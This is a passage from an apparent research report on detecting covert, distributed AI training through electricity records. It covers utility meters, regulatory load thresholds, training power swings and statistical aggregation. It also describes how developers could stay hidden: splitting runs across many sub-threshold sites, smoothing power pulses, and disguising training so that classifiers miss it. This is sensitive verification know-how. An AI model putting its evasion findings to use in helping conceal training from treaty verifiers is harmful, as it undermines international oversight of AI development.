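| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months | 200 kW |
| Rahman, current conditions | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months | 300 kW |
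| Epoch AI, investment left out | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months | 150 kW |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months | 55 kW |

The limit is the optimal length for a run, and a somewhat longer run delivers only slightly less effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) by the same date. In the basic model, a run twice as long as the optimum delivers 26% less. The 300-day run loses about 1% at Epoch AI's rates and a third at Rahman's current rates. A two-year run would lose more than half at Epoch AI's rates and over 90% at Rahman's, so a company in a race would have little reason to attempt one.

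### Longer runs under a treaty

The treaty row in the table shows how much the limit depends on the pace of progress. Rahman considers a developer who trains in secret while an agreement like the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is in force. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumed that hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, and that investment would grow by 3%. A developer would then gain less by waiting for better chips or methods, so the formula gives a limit of 740 days. Over a run of that length, each of the 100 sites would draw about 55 kW.

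These growth rates are hypothetical, and the result depends mostly on software. If software improved by 20% a year instead of 50%, the limit would rise to 3.7 years. If it stopped improving, the formula would give a limit of more than 11 years, though other constraints would matter long before then. An agreement that slows research therefore removes much of the economic pressure to train quickly. A power threshold based on the length of today's commercial runs would be too high under the treaty, because developers could train for longer at lower power.

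### What waiting costs

A slow run risks producing an outdated model. If software keeps improving threefold a year, then by the end of a 740-day run other developers could train an equally good model with about a ninth of the operations. If software improved at the treaty rates instead, they would need a little under half of the operations. Errors discovered late also waste more time when a run is slow. Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs can force developers to throw away half-finished runs.

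Using fewer chips for longer does not raise the expected number of hardware failures if the total chip-hours stay the same. Meta recorded 419 failures while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which Rahman converts to one per 50,000 chip-hours. The worked example uses about 70 million chip-hours, so the developer should expect around 1,400 failures, whether it runs 29,000 chips for 100 days or 9,700 chips for 300. The slower run has about five failures a day instead of 14. Keeping all the chips and slowing them down would triple the chip-hours and could cause many more failures, unless the chips last longer at lower power. Low-communication training can also continue while some of the sites are down.

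The cumulative chance of discovery also grows with every month of operation. Rahman expects whistleblower programs, inspections and financial investigations to work better against long operations, which gives a developer a reason to finish sooner. But a shorter run takes more chips, more money and either more sites or larger ones, all of which leave evidence. Rahman concludes that some developers, including those training the most capable models, would probably still choose long runs. Forcing them to finish sooner would not solve the verifier's problem, because in Rahman's simulations even six-month runs on small sites far exceed the thresholds in current laws and proposals.

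## What utilities and grid operators record at each size of load

If the training run in the worked example is divided among 100 sites, each site draws roughly 0.1 to 1 MW, depending on how long the run lasts and how much computation distribution wastes. The utility meters any site that buys its electricity, so it has a record of the load from the first day. Whether anyone looks at the record depends on how the load compares with the capacity of the equipment that serves it and with the size thresholds in official rules.

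### From the customer's meter to the transmission grid

Transmission lines carry electricity across a region to substations, where transformers reduce the voltage. Feeders, the medium-voltage lines that run along streets, carry it to small local transformers, which reduce the voltage again and supply the buildings. Utilities take readings more often at the higher-voltage stages, but each reading there covers more customers. The table gives typical North American values, which vary considerably between utilities.

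| Level | Usual capacity | What the utility measures | How often | Who sees it | New steady load that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meter | a few kW to several MW | energy, and peak demand for businesses | every 15 to 60 minutes | billing staff and the customer | any |
| Local transformer | 25 kW to 2.5 MW | usually nothing directly | – | distribution engineers, by adding up meters | tens of kW in a residential street |
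| Feeder | 5 to 10 MW | current and voltage at the substation end | every few seconds | the utility's control room | about 1 MW |
| Substation | 20 to 100 MW | power through each transformer | every few seconds | the control room, often the grid operator | 5 to 10 MW |
| Transmission grid | many GW | flows on major lines, totals by area | every few seconds | the grid operator | hundreds of MW |

Only the customer's meter measures one building's use separately. Most American customers now have smart meters, which send readings to the utility at least once a day. A 0.4 MW site running day and night would use 9,600 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly as much as an average American home uses in a year. The billing software would still not normally flag steady use at the level the customer applied for, because utilities set it to detect missing readings, sudden jumps and other signs of a broken or bypassed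 meter.

A pole-mounted transformer on a residential street supplies several homes and can usually carry only 25 to 50 kW. A 100 kW load would overload it, so the utility would have to install a larger one first.

A feeder might carry 8 MW at the evening peak and 4 MW at night. A new site with a constant load of 1 MW would raise the night load by 25%, enough for a planning engineer to notice. A 100 kW site would raise it by 2.5%, less than the difference between a mild night and a cold one.

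Grid operators balance supply and demand over a whole region, and mostly see totals for each substation rather than individual customers. PJM, the operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois, was serving about 100 GW on July 22, 2026. Day-ahead demand forecasts are commonly off by 1 or 2%, or 1 to 2 GW at that load. A 1 GW training run divided among 100 sites in PJM's area would be no larger than the usual error.

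On that same day, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected themselves from PJM's grid after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) describes this as the largest such event in PJM's history. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), citing PJM's own review, reports that total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM could not miss a sudden loss of almost 3.8 GW, but load of that size looks like ordinary growth in demand when it arrives over several years. PJM forecasts that its peak will rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the increase.

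That forecast appears in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States. FERC was concerned that without clearer rules, PJM would lack the continuing visibility of large loads, meaning customers of 50 MW or more, that it needs to run the grid reliably. Grid operators have far less information about smaller customers.

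### How large ordinary connections are

A connection's capacity follows from its voltage and the current its wires and fuses can carry. The first four rows below are calculated from common American ratings.

| Customer | Typical connection | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| House | 200 amperes at 240 volts | 48 kW |
| Small shop | 200 amperes at 208 volts, three-phase | 72 kW |
| Small factory | 800 amperes at 480 volts, three-phase | 670 kW |
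| Larger factory or small data center | 1,200 amperes at 480 volts, three-phase | 1 MW |
| Mid-size data center | one or more feeders | 5 to 30 MW |
| Large AI campus | its own transmission substation | 100 MW to over 1 GW |

Most customers use only a small part of this capacity. An American house draws about 1.2 kW on average, a fortieth of its maximum, and utilities size shared equipment assuming that neighbours will not all peak at the same time. AI hardware runs much closer to its limit, so a training site with an ordinary connection can have an unusually high electricity bill.

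The strictest proposed rules, in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 22 kW, less than half of what an American house connection can carry. No utility could identify such a group from the size of its connection.

### The application for a connection

A customer who needs a new or larger connection has to apply for it before using it. The application gives the address, the expected peak load, the start date and usually the type of business. For a shop, the utility checks the local transformer and may finish within weeks. A 1 MW load normally requires a new transformer and a check of the feeder, while a 10 MW load can require a substation study and a year or more of construction.

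The application also gives the site's intended size, which early meter readings may not show. Transmission owners in PJM told FERC that many data centers start with loads far below what they eventually reach. A verifier who relied on the first few months of readings could therefore mistake a large site for a small one.

Applications are less reliable evidence of what will be built, because developers often ask several utilities for power but use only one connection. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the queue at ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, had reached 474 GW, nearly five times the load on PJM's much larger system on the day of the July fault. Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections in August 2026 while the state audited the queue. Projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their ownership,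 finances, water use and effects on the community, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). Ownership is the most useful of these to a verifier because it can link sites that otherwise appear unrelated.

Rules against duplicate requests come close to providing such links. The bill text from the Texas Legislature (2025) requires a large customer to tell the utility about any similar request it is pursuing, inside or outside the state, if approval of that request would lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw the Texas one. A developer who intends to build every site therefore has nothing to disclose. The bill also restricts the utility from sharing the information. FERC suggested a broader duty for PJM, under which applicants would disclose any substantially similar pending request for the same customer. Both provisions cover only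 loads that meet the official size thresholds.

Utilities receive no application when a customer's load grows within the capacity of its existing connection. Only meter readings show that growth, so a verifier would need them as well as the applications.

### Official size thresholds

The Texas standards have the highest threshold, which the bill sets at 75 MW unless the state's Public Utility Commission decides that a lower one is necessary. The commission published a draft rule for loads of 75 MW or more on March 12, 2026, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. It adopted the standards on September 18, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT now studies projects of 75 MW or more in batches instead of one at a time.

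In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads, which FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* generally defines as those above 20 MW. Among commenters, the Illinois attorney general supported 20 or 50 MW, while the Michigan utility DTE wanted between 50 and 100 MW. FERC used a higher threshold in its June 2026 order to PJM, where it considered it reasonable to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a generator.

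PJM may propose a different definition, and the law firm Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) stresses that FERC's orders do not impose a single national tariff. In November, PJM proposed to review large loads and new power plants in a single one-year study (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, has its own category, "computational load," for loads above 50 MW that include at least 25 MW of IT demand (Howland, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, 2026).

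In April 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, proposed to register the owners of computing loads that contribute to a total of 20 MW or more at one connection of at least 60 kilovolts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), an owner with only 1 MW of computing behind such a connection would have qualified. In August NERC raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. It kept those figures in its October version, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). POWER Magazine's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

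Registration would not show whether a site trains AI. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), an urgent notice to grid companies, groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers because all three can disturb the grid in similar ways. It also calls for action on fault recorders and other instruments, which would give engineers better measurements of known large sites.

European rules cover much smaller sites because their purpose is energy efficiency. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report figures such as floor area, energy and water use, and waste heat every year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, applies to data centers with a rated connection of at least 300 kW, not counting duplicate supplies for backup. Both thresholds are based on capacity rather than consumption,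 so a site's full capacity counts even if it runs its chips slowly.

The US Energy Information Administration's survey of commercial buildings has no power threshold. It samples several thousand of the nearly six million commercial buildings larger than 1,000 square feet, so it would probably miss any particular training site. In early 2024 the agency tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use, but withdrew that survey after the industry sued.

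The last column of the next table shows how long a site at each threshold would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed limit for a training run. The calculation uses the H100s, efficiency and PUE from the worked example.

| Rule | Threshold | Position in late 2026 | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas connection standards | 75 MW, or lower if the regulator decides | adopted in September | 13 hours |
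| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW, above 69 kilovolts | grid operators have proposed their own rules | 19 hours |
| NERC registration | 50 MW of computing, at least 100 kilovolts | proposal sent to FERC | 19 hours |
| US federal proposal of 2025 | above 20 MW | followed by FERC's 50 MW suggestion | 2 days |
| EU data center reporting | 500 kW of installed IT | reporting began in 2024 | 75 days |
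| German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW rated connection | limit as passed in 2023 | 134 days |
| EIA commercial buildings survey | 1,000 square feet, no power limit | voluntary sample | – |

American officials set their thresholds to protect the grid, and the 2026 changes moved those thresholds further from what a verifier of a strict treaty would need. The European limits are closer to what a verifier would need. In the worked example, each of the 100 sites has about 370 kW of IT power, which is below the EU limit but above the German one. With the loss from distributing the training, estimated earlier, each site would draw about 1 MW and exceed both limits.

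Operators file the European reports themselves, and someone running a secret site is unlikely to file one. The EU publishes only aggregated results, and the directive exempts data centers used only for defence or civil protection. A verifier with access to the individual entries could still use them to remove declared data centers from a utility's list of large, steady customers, which would leave fewer accounts to explain.

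### Sites of 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

A 10 MW site would get individual attention from its utility. It would need at least one feeder of its own, and perhaps a new substation transformer. Its yearly bill would be around $7 million at typical American industrial prices, and it might be a small municipal utility's largest customer. But it is below all the American large-load thresholds in the table, so the grid operator might see it only as part of a substation's total load. In the EU it would have to report as a data center.

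Engineers would probably review a 1 MW site once, when it applied for a connection. After that, it would be one of many large commercial accounts, with a bill of about $1 million a year. Its IT power would be roughly 930 kW, which is above both European limits.

A 100 kW site would be one account among many. It might need a new local transformer, as a supermarket would, and its electricity would cost a little over $100,000 a year. No large-load or data center rules would apply to it. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinguishing power signature at this size.

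A 100 MW run could therefore appear in utility records as ten major construction projects or as a thousand routine accounts. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, and none would necessarily serve more than a few of the thousand sites. A divided run uses more energy, but regional totals would still be of limited help in detecting it. With the estimated losses, the worked example draws 156 MW across 1,000 sites, about half a percent of the data center growth that PJM expects by 2030.

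### Electricity that never passes through the utility's meter

A utility's meter records the power a site takes from the grid. If the site has its own generator, the meter shows only its consumption minus its own production, and a site with no grid connection does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a basic limit of power monitoring at any scale. They add that private power supplies may become normal under policies that encourage data centers to bring their own generation, and would then be weak evidence of the owner's intentions.

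Billing rules can widen the gap between a site's consumption and the figures a grid operator uses. PJM used to let customers subtract any amount of load served by on-site generators when it calculated transmission charges. According to the National Law Review, FERC has accepted a 50 MW limit that doesn't count backup generators. All three example sites are well below that limit.

Texas asks for more information about its largest customers. A presentation by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) lists a duty to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of a site's demand, so that ERCOT can order their use in an emergency. The state has also adopted a rule on large customers that connect beside existing power plants, set out in the commission's *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*. The rule gives officials a record of some loads that an ordinary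 grid meter would understate.

On-site generation leaves other evidence. A gas engine turns about 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 10 MW site would burn gas at a rate of 25 MW, or about 2,400 cubic metres an hour. A pipeline company would meter that flow, and in many places an engine plant of this size needs an air-quality permit. The site would also release about 25 MW of heat instead of 10 MW. A 100 kW site would use about as much gas as a large building's boiler, so a gas company would have as little reason as an electric utility to look into it.

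### What a verifier would need from utilities

Utilities collect their data to keep the grid stable, send correct bills and find theft. They can detect theft by comparing the power leaving a transformer with the total recorded by its customers' meters, but a training site that pays for its electricity causes no discrepancy. Staff would search for AI training only if someone asked them to, as police have asked utilities for records of suspected indoor cannabis farms. Privacy law or commercial confidentiality may require a legal order first.

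Researchers disagree about whether a verifier could do without the utilities' cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among the methods that a state can use without the other side's consent, since the state might obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the utilities' cooperation necessary. Which view is right probably depends on the size of the site. A few well-placed measurements could reveal an unexplained load of 100 MW on the transmission grid. Only customer meters distinguish a 100 kW site from its neighbours, and the meter records are spread over thousands of companies.

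A verifier who obtains a site's energy readings can convert them into an estimate of the operations performed, as Wasil and colleagues propose, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on the type of chip. In the worked example, a 1 MW site running for 100 days could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, or 5.9 × 10²⁴ on Grace Blackwell chips. If the chips were answering customers' questions, none of those operations would count as training. The readings can therefore give only an upper limit on the training a site could have done, based on an assumption about the best available chips. For a declared site, a verifier can check the owner's account against that limit.

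## What the pattern of electricity use over time can show

Total consumption limits how much training a site could have done. Readings taken every 15 minutes or every hour also show when the site used electricity, which helps identify what kind of customer it is. Training continues day and night, so a training site's load barely changes between noon and midnight or between Wednesday and Sunday.

### A steady load

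Utilities measure how steady a load is by its load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. An office building that draws 400 kW for ten hours each weekday and 100 kW at other times averages 189 kW, so its load factor is 0.47. In the worked example, each of the 100 sites has about 370 kW of IT power. If cooling and other overhead add 5% on a cool night and 15% on a hot afternoon, the site's load ranges from 389 to 426 kW, and its load factor for the day is about 0.95. Hardware failures would lower the load factor a little. Using fewer chips for longer, or dividing the run among more sites, reduces each site's load without making it less steady.

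A flat load is difficult to attribute to training because many ordinary customers also have one. Besides cryptocurrency mines, factories and hospitals, Koopmanschap and Barten list conventional data centers, telephone exchanges and cold-storage warehouses. Some of these differ from training in detail, since refrigeration works harder in hot weather and hospitals are busier by day. A cryptocurrency mine is the closest match, because its machines also run at constant full power.

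### Recognising computing loads from ordinary meters

Utilities have searched for hidden cryptocurrency mines for years, and their methods are the closest thing to a test on training sites. A Chinese patent, *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium*, relies mainly on how steady a customer's electricity use is. It flags customers whose daily use stays above a cutoff for several days and varies by less than a set amount. It also compares the output of any power plant linked to the customer with what the plant feeds into the grid, which could reveal some loads that a grid meter misses.

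Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri (2025), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, used 15-minute readings from 58 customers of an Iranian utility, 41 of them miners. Algorithms that sorted the customers into two groups without labelled examples were right 74% of the time, and those that learned from labelled examples were right 85% of the time. The first result is barely better than the 71% that would come from calling every customer a miner. Miners are also far rarer among a utility's real customers than in this sample, and the test can't show how many non-miners the method would flag. *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, which used data from the same utility, notes that many normal customers behave much like those with hidden mining machines.

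*Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (www1.ru, 2025) reports a higher figure, 98% accuracy, for a method from Russia's South Ural State University. The university built the method into smart meters to find miners who connect up to 200 kW under household contracts. But the 98% appears to measure how accurately the method predicted the consumption of homes in nine cities, not how many miners it caught.

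Infrequent meter readings can reveal some kinds of equipment. Petralia and Charpentier (2023), in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, tried to recognise 13 household appliances from half-hourly data and got promising results for some of them. An algorithm can learn the pattern an appliance makes as it switches on and off, but a training site's steady power use gives it much less to learn from.

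Another approach is to examine the shape of the electric current. Many computer power supplies draw current in short pulses, which adds harmonics, currents at multiples of the grid's 50 or 60 cycles per second. In a three-phase building, most currents cancel in the neutral, the shared return wire, but every third harmonic adds up there. In *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems*, Gül measured a group of 10 computers and a group of 40, each with a server. These harmonics dominated the neutral current in both groups, more strongly in the larger one.

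Gül used ordinary desktop computers and gives no accuracy figure. Electronic lighting and backup power supplies can produce the same harmonics, so Gül recommends the method only for choosing which sites to inspect. It may work less well on AI servers, whose power supplies usually contain circuits that smooth the current.

### Swings within training

At a finer time scale, a training site's load fluctuates widely. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the cause. During each step, all the chips first compute at close to their maximum power. They then exchange their corrections, and their draw can fall close to the idle level until the next step begins. The cycle repeats at least once a second in some jobs and once every tens of seconds in others. In readings from a large job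 on H100 racks, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). The chips also wait together when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart after a failure.

During AI training, power use at a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts because the chips increase and decrease their draw together. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* contrasts this with conventional data centers, where servers get busy at different times. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of machines, while synchronized fluctuations grow in proportion to the number. For 10,000 chips, the synchronized total is 100 times larger. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), models that answer users' questions do not create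 similar patterns.

Estimates of the power drop during each exchange vary. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100 as seen from the grid, or 67 MW for 100,000 chips. A widely used model of training power, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), assumes a drop of about 30%. For the 290 chips at one site in the worked example, these figures imply a swing of roughly 70 to 190 kW on a load of 0.4 MW. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 Hz, while the chips are computing.

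### Which instruments could see the swings

A 15-minute reading averages 900 one-second cycles, so the highs and lows cancel almost completely. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a regular fluctuation of f cycles per second to at most 1/(π × f × τ) of its size, which is about 1/2,800 for a one-second cycle and a 15-minute reading. The main component of the swing at a 0.4 MW site is around 70 kW, so at most about 25 watts would remain, and hourly readings would leave a quarter as much. Both amounts are far smaller than the error of a normal commercial meter.

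The next table compares the patterns with the instruments. The sizes are estimates for a 0.4 MW site from the worked example.

| Pattern | How often | Change in load | Instrument that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple while computing | 5 to 30 times a second | no estimate | power-quality recorder |
| Computing, then exchanging data | about once a second to once every tens of seconds | 70 to 190 kW | meter with at least two readings a second |
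| Saving a checkpoint | minutes to hours apart | up to 190 kW | readings every few seconds, if the pause lasts that long |
| Long pause to exchange updates between sites | every 45 minutes in INTELLECT-1 | about 220 kW | 15-minute meter |
| Start and end of the run | once | 0.4 MW | any meter |

Grid operators have faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current at major substations and typically report 30 or 60 times a second. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. But these instruments measure the transmission grid, where a 0.4 MW site is a tiny part of the flow. Other industries also cause rapid swings. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas grid reliability official who compared the load profiles of AI data centers to those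 of steel mills.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out what a meter on a data center's own supply would need to detect training. They simulated a data center that was either training a large model or answering questions with a finished one, while also running smaller jobs. The length of a training step drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone as its pitch changes amid noise. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the records without a large run. To achieve this, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

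A false alarm rate of 1% per five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data center, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined a full day of records, which reduced the rate to about 0.1% per day. They also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. The most effective method escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day, but small-scale experiments suggest it would require 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

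These results come from simulated power data, and the model of question-answering has not been checked against real measurements. The method detects regular cycles whatever their cause, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of questions, other repetitive computing and a chip's own power controls can also produce them.

Tests on real hardware show that a probe at the chip can identify the type of work it is running. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, question-answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. It still detected training well under most attempts to disguise it, but missed one kind of disguised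 training in 12 to 52% of recordings until they added a further rule. A verifier could use such a probe at a known site with the owner's consent or under a treaty, but not to search for unknown sites.

A meter on a small site's own supply should still record a clear cycle, because the chips inside each site normally work in step even in low-communication training. The swing is smaller at a smaller site, but it stays about the same relative to the rest of the site's load. The signal weakens as the meter moves further from the site. On a feeder carrying 8 MW, the swing from one 0.4 MW site would be about 1 to 2% of the load. To use the fast cycle in a search, a verifier would therefore need meters that sample quickly at thousands of buildings, or a reason to suspect a few of them.

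### Why a missing swing proves little

Operators have ordinary reasons to remove the swings in power demand. Rapid, regular swings can damage generators, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that limit how strongly a customer's load may oscillate. Nvidia builds power smoothing into its newer systems. Ardestani and colleagues report that software smoothing completely removed the training pulses on a large Meta cluster.

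A verifier who finds a smooth load can't rule out training, because the site may have smoothed it. Smoothing doesn't hide how much energy the site uses, and some methods increase it. Choukse and colleagues simulated one that raised consumption by 10.5%. Smoothing over a few seconds also leaves 15-minute readings as flat as before. If a site stores energy to smooth its load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, which requires access to the site.

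### Whether the sites rise and fall together

If the sites in one run shared a pattern, a verifier could look for many weak copies of it instead of one strong signal. With the standard training method, the sites would share the fast cycle, because every chip waits for the others at each step. Choukse and colleagues note that one job can span several data centers on the same grid, making the swings visible across that grid. The total power draw of the 29,000 chips in the worked example would swing by up to 19 MW. For comparison, Choukse and colleagues describe a faulty power plant in Florida that in January 2019 set off oscillations in the grid with swings of about 200 MW.

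In low-communication training, each site takes its own steps at its own pace, so the sites' fast cycles fall out of sync. The combined swing of 100 such sites would typically be about 2 MW, a tenth of what it would be if they were in sync.

Slower changes in load may still happen at all the sites together. In INTELLECT-1, training stopped for 7 minutes in every 45 while the sites exchanged updates. If the sites in the worked example did the same and their chips sat idle during the exchange, each site's load would fall by about 220 kW. A 15-minute reading that contained the whole pause would be about 100 kW lower than the readings before and after it, and the dip would appear at all 100 sites at once. Newer methods that avoid most of the wait would also remove most of the dip. The main remaining shared changes would then be at the start and end of the run and during any interruption by the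 coordinator.

### Adding up many meters

Suppose that a verifier adds up the readings of M meters, of which N belong to training sites. When the load at every training site changes by the same amount a, the sum changes by N × a. Each meter also varies randomly by a typical amount σ (its standard deviation). If these variations are independent, their variances add up to M × σ², so the noise in the sum is σ × √M. The signal-to-noise ratio is

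SNR = N × a / (σ × √M)

For 100 sites among 100,000 meters, the ratio of the sites' combined change to the noise in the summed readings is 100/√100,000 × a/σ, or about 0.3 × a/σ, where a is the shared change at each site and σ is a meter's usual variation. Even if a is as large as σ, the combined change is only about a third of the noise, which is too small to detect from a single reading.

Repeated readings help if the pattern recurs at times the verifier knows or can guess. Adding up K readings multiplies the signal by K but independent noise by only √K, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √K. The table shows how many readings it takes to reach a ratio of 5, a threshold strict enough to account for the verifier trying many possible schedules.

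| a/σ | Ratio in one reading | Readings needed | Time at 15 minutes each | Time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 250 | 2.6 days | 10 days |
| 0.3 | 0.095 | 2,800 | 29 days | 116 days |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 25,000 | 260 days | 2.9 years |

A 100-day run would end before hourly readings revealed a fluctuation of 0.3σ. The verifier would need only a tenth as many readings if it first used load factors to narrow 100,000 meters to 10,000 without excluding any of the training sites.

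In the formula, dividing a run among twice as many sites, each half the size, halves a and leaves N × a the same. The signal in the sum gets weaker only if the sites' power use stops rising and falling together, or if the sites spread over a larger area and the verifier has to include more meters.

The weakest assumption is that ordinary customers' loads vary independently. Customers respond to the same weather, working hours and holidays, so this shared variation grows with M instead of √M. If a passing cloud or a football match changed the load at each of 100,000 meters by 1 kW, the total would change by 100 MW. The INTELLECT-1 schedule would change it by 10 MW. A verifier would first have to subtract the effects of weather and the calendar, and the remaining error could still exceed the signal.

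A verifier with access to individual readings could instead look for pairs of meters whose readings rise and fall together, without knowing the schedule in advance. If a equals σ, the readings from two training sites have a correlation of 0.5. Again assuming independent noise, about 130 readings from each meter would be enough to distinguish such a pair from chance matches among the 5 billion possible pairs. In practice, shops that open at the same hour would also produce many matches.

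No one has tested these methods on distributed training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single data center and left out runs whose chips aren't synchronized, and the Iranian researchers classified customers one at a time. A first test would need meter readings from the sites of a known distributed run and from thousands of ordinary customers over the same weeks.

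## How many ordinary buildings have a similar load

A steady load is stronger evidence of AI training if few other customers have one. A large country probably has hundreds to a few thousand customers with steady loads above 10 MW, and tens or hundreds of thousands with steady loads above 100 kW. No one has counted them directly, so a verifier has to estimate the numbers from surveys of data centers, cryptocurrency mines and commercial buildings.

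### Data centers

The most cited estimate is more than three years old. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed a significant number, especially in China and among the smaller data centers that companies run for themselves.

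Newer counts cover only parts of this population. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more planned. The existing sites alone slightly exceed the top of the 2023 range for sites over 10 MW, although Synergy doesn't define "large" in megawatts. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) estimates that neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI, run 696 data centers.

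*Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development. The large ones use much of the electricity. A Harvard-led study, reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), estimated that 403 data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 23 MW each on average. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for all American data centers at 192 TWh in 2024. If the other 2,600 or so used the rest, they would average about 5 MW each. This is only a rough guide, since the two estimates may not cover the same year.

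The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) may soon produce an official count of US data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. In November 2026 it proposed surveying them yearly, and Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses. If each response covers one data center and the United States has about a third of the world's total, as Pilz and Heim thought, there are about 4,000 of this size worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow that number to between 1,325 and 30,000.

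The proposed EIA survey would leave out the 0.4 MW sites of the worked example. The EIA would also publish the results only as totals, so a verifier would learn how many data centers there are but not where they are. Form 861, which utilities fill in, may become another source of data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to the form.

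### Server rooms in ordinary buildings

Many ordinary buildings contain a data center. EIA's *Table B21. Energy end uses, number of buildings, 2018* shows that 116,000 of the 5.9 million U.S. commercial buildings had a data center or server farm, and 1.2 million had a server closet. GlobalSpec quoted an earlier EIA estimate of 97,000 buildings with data centers. Of those, more than half were offices, 13,000 were used for education and 4,000 were hospitals or similar buildings.

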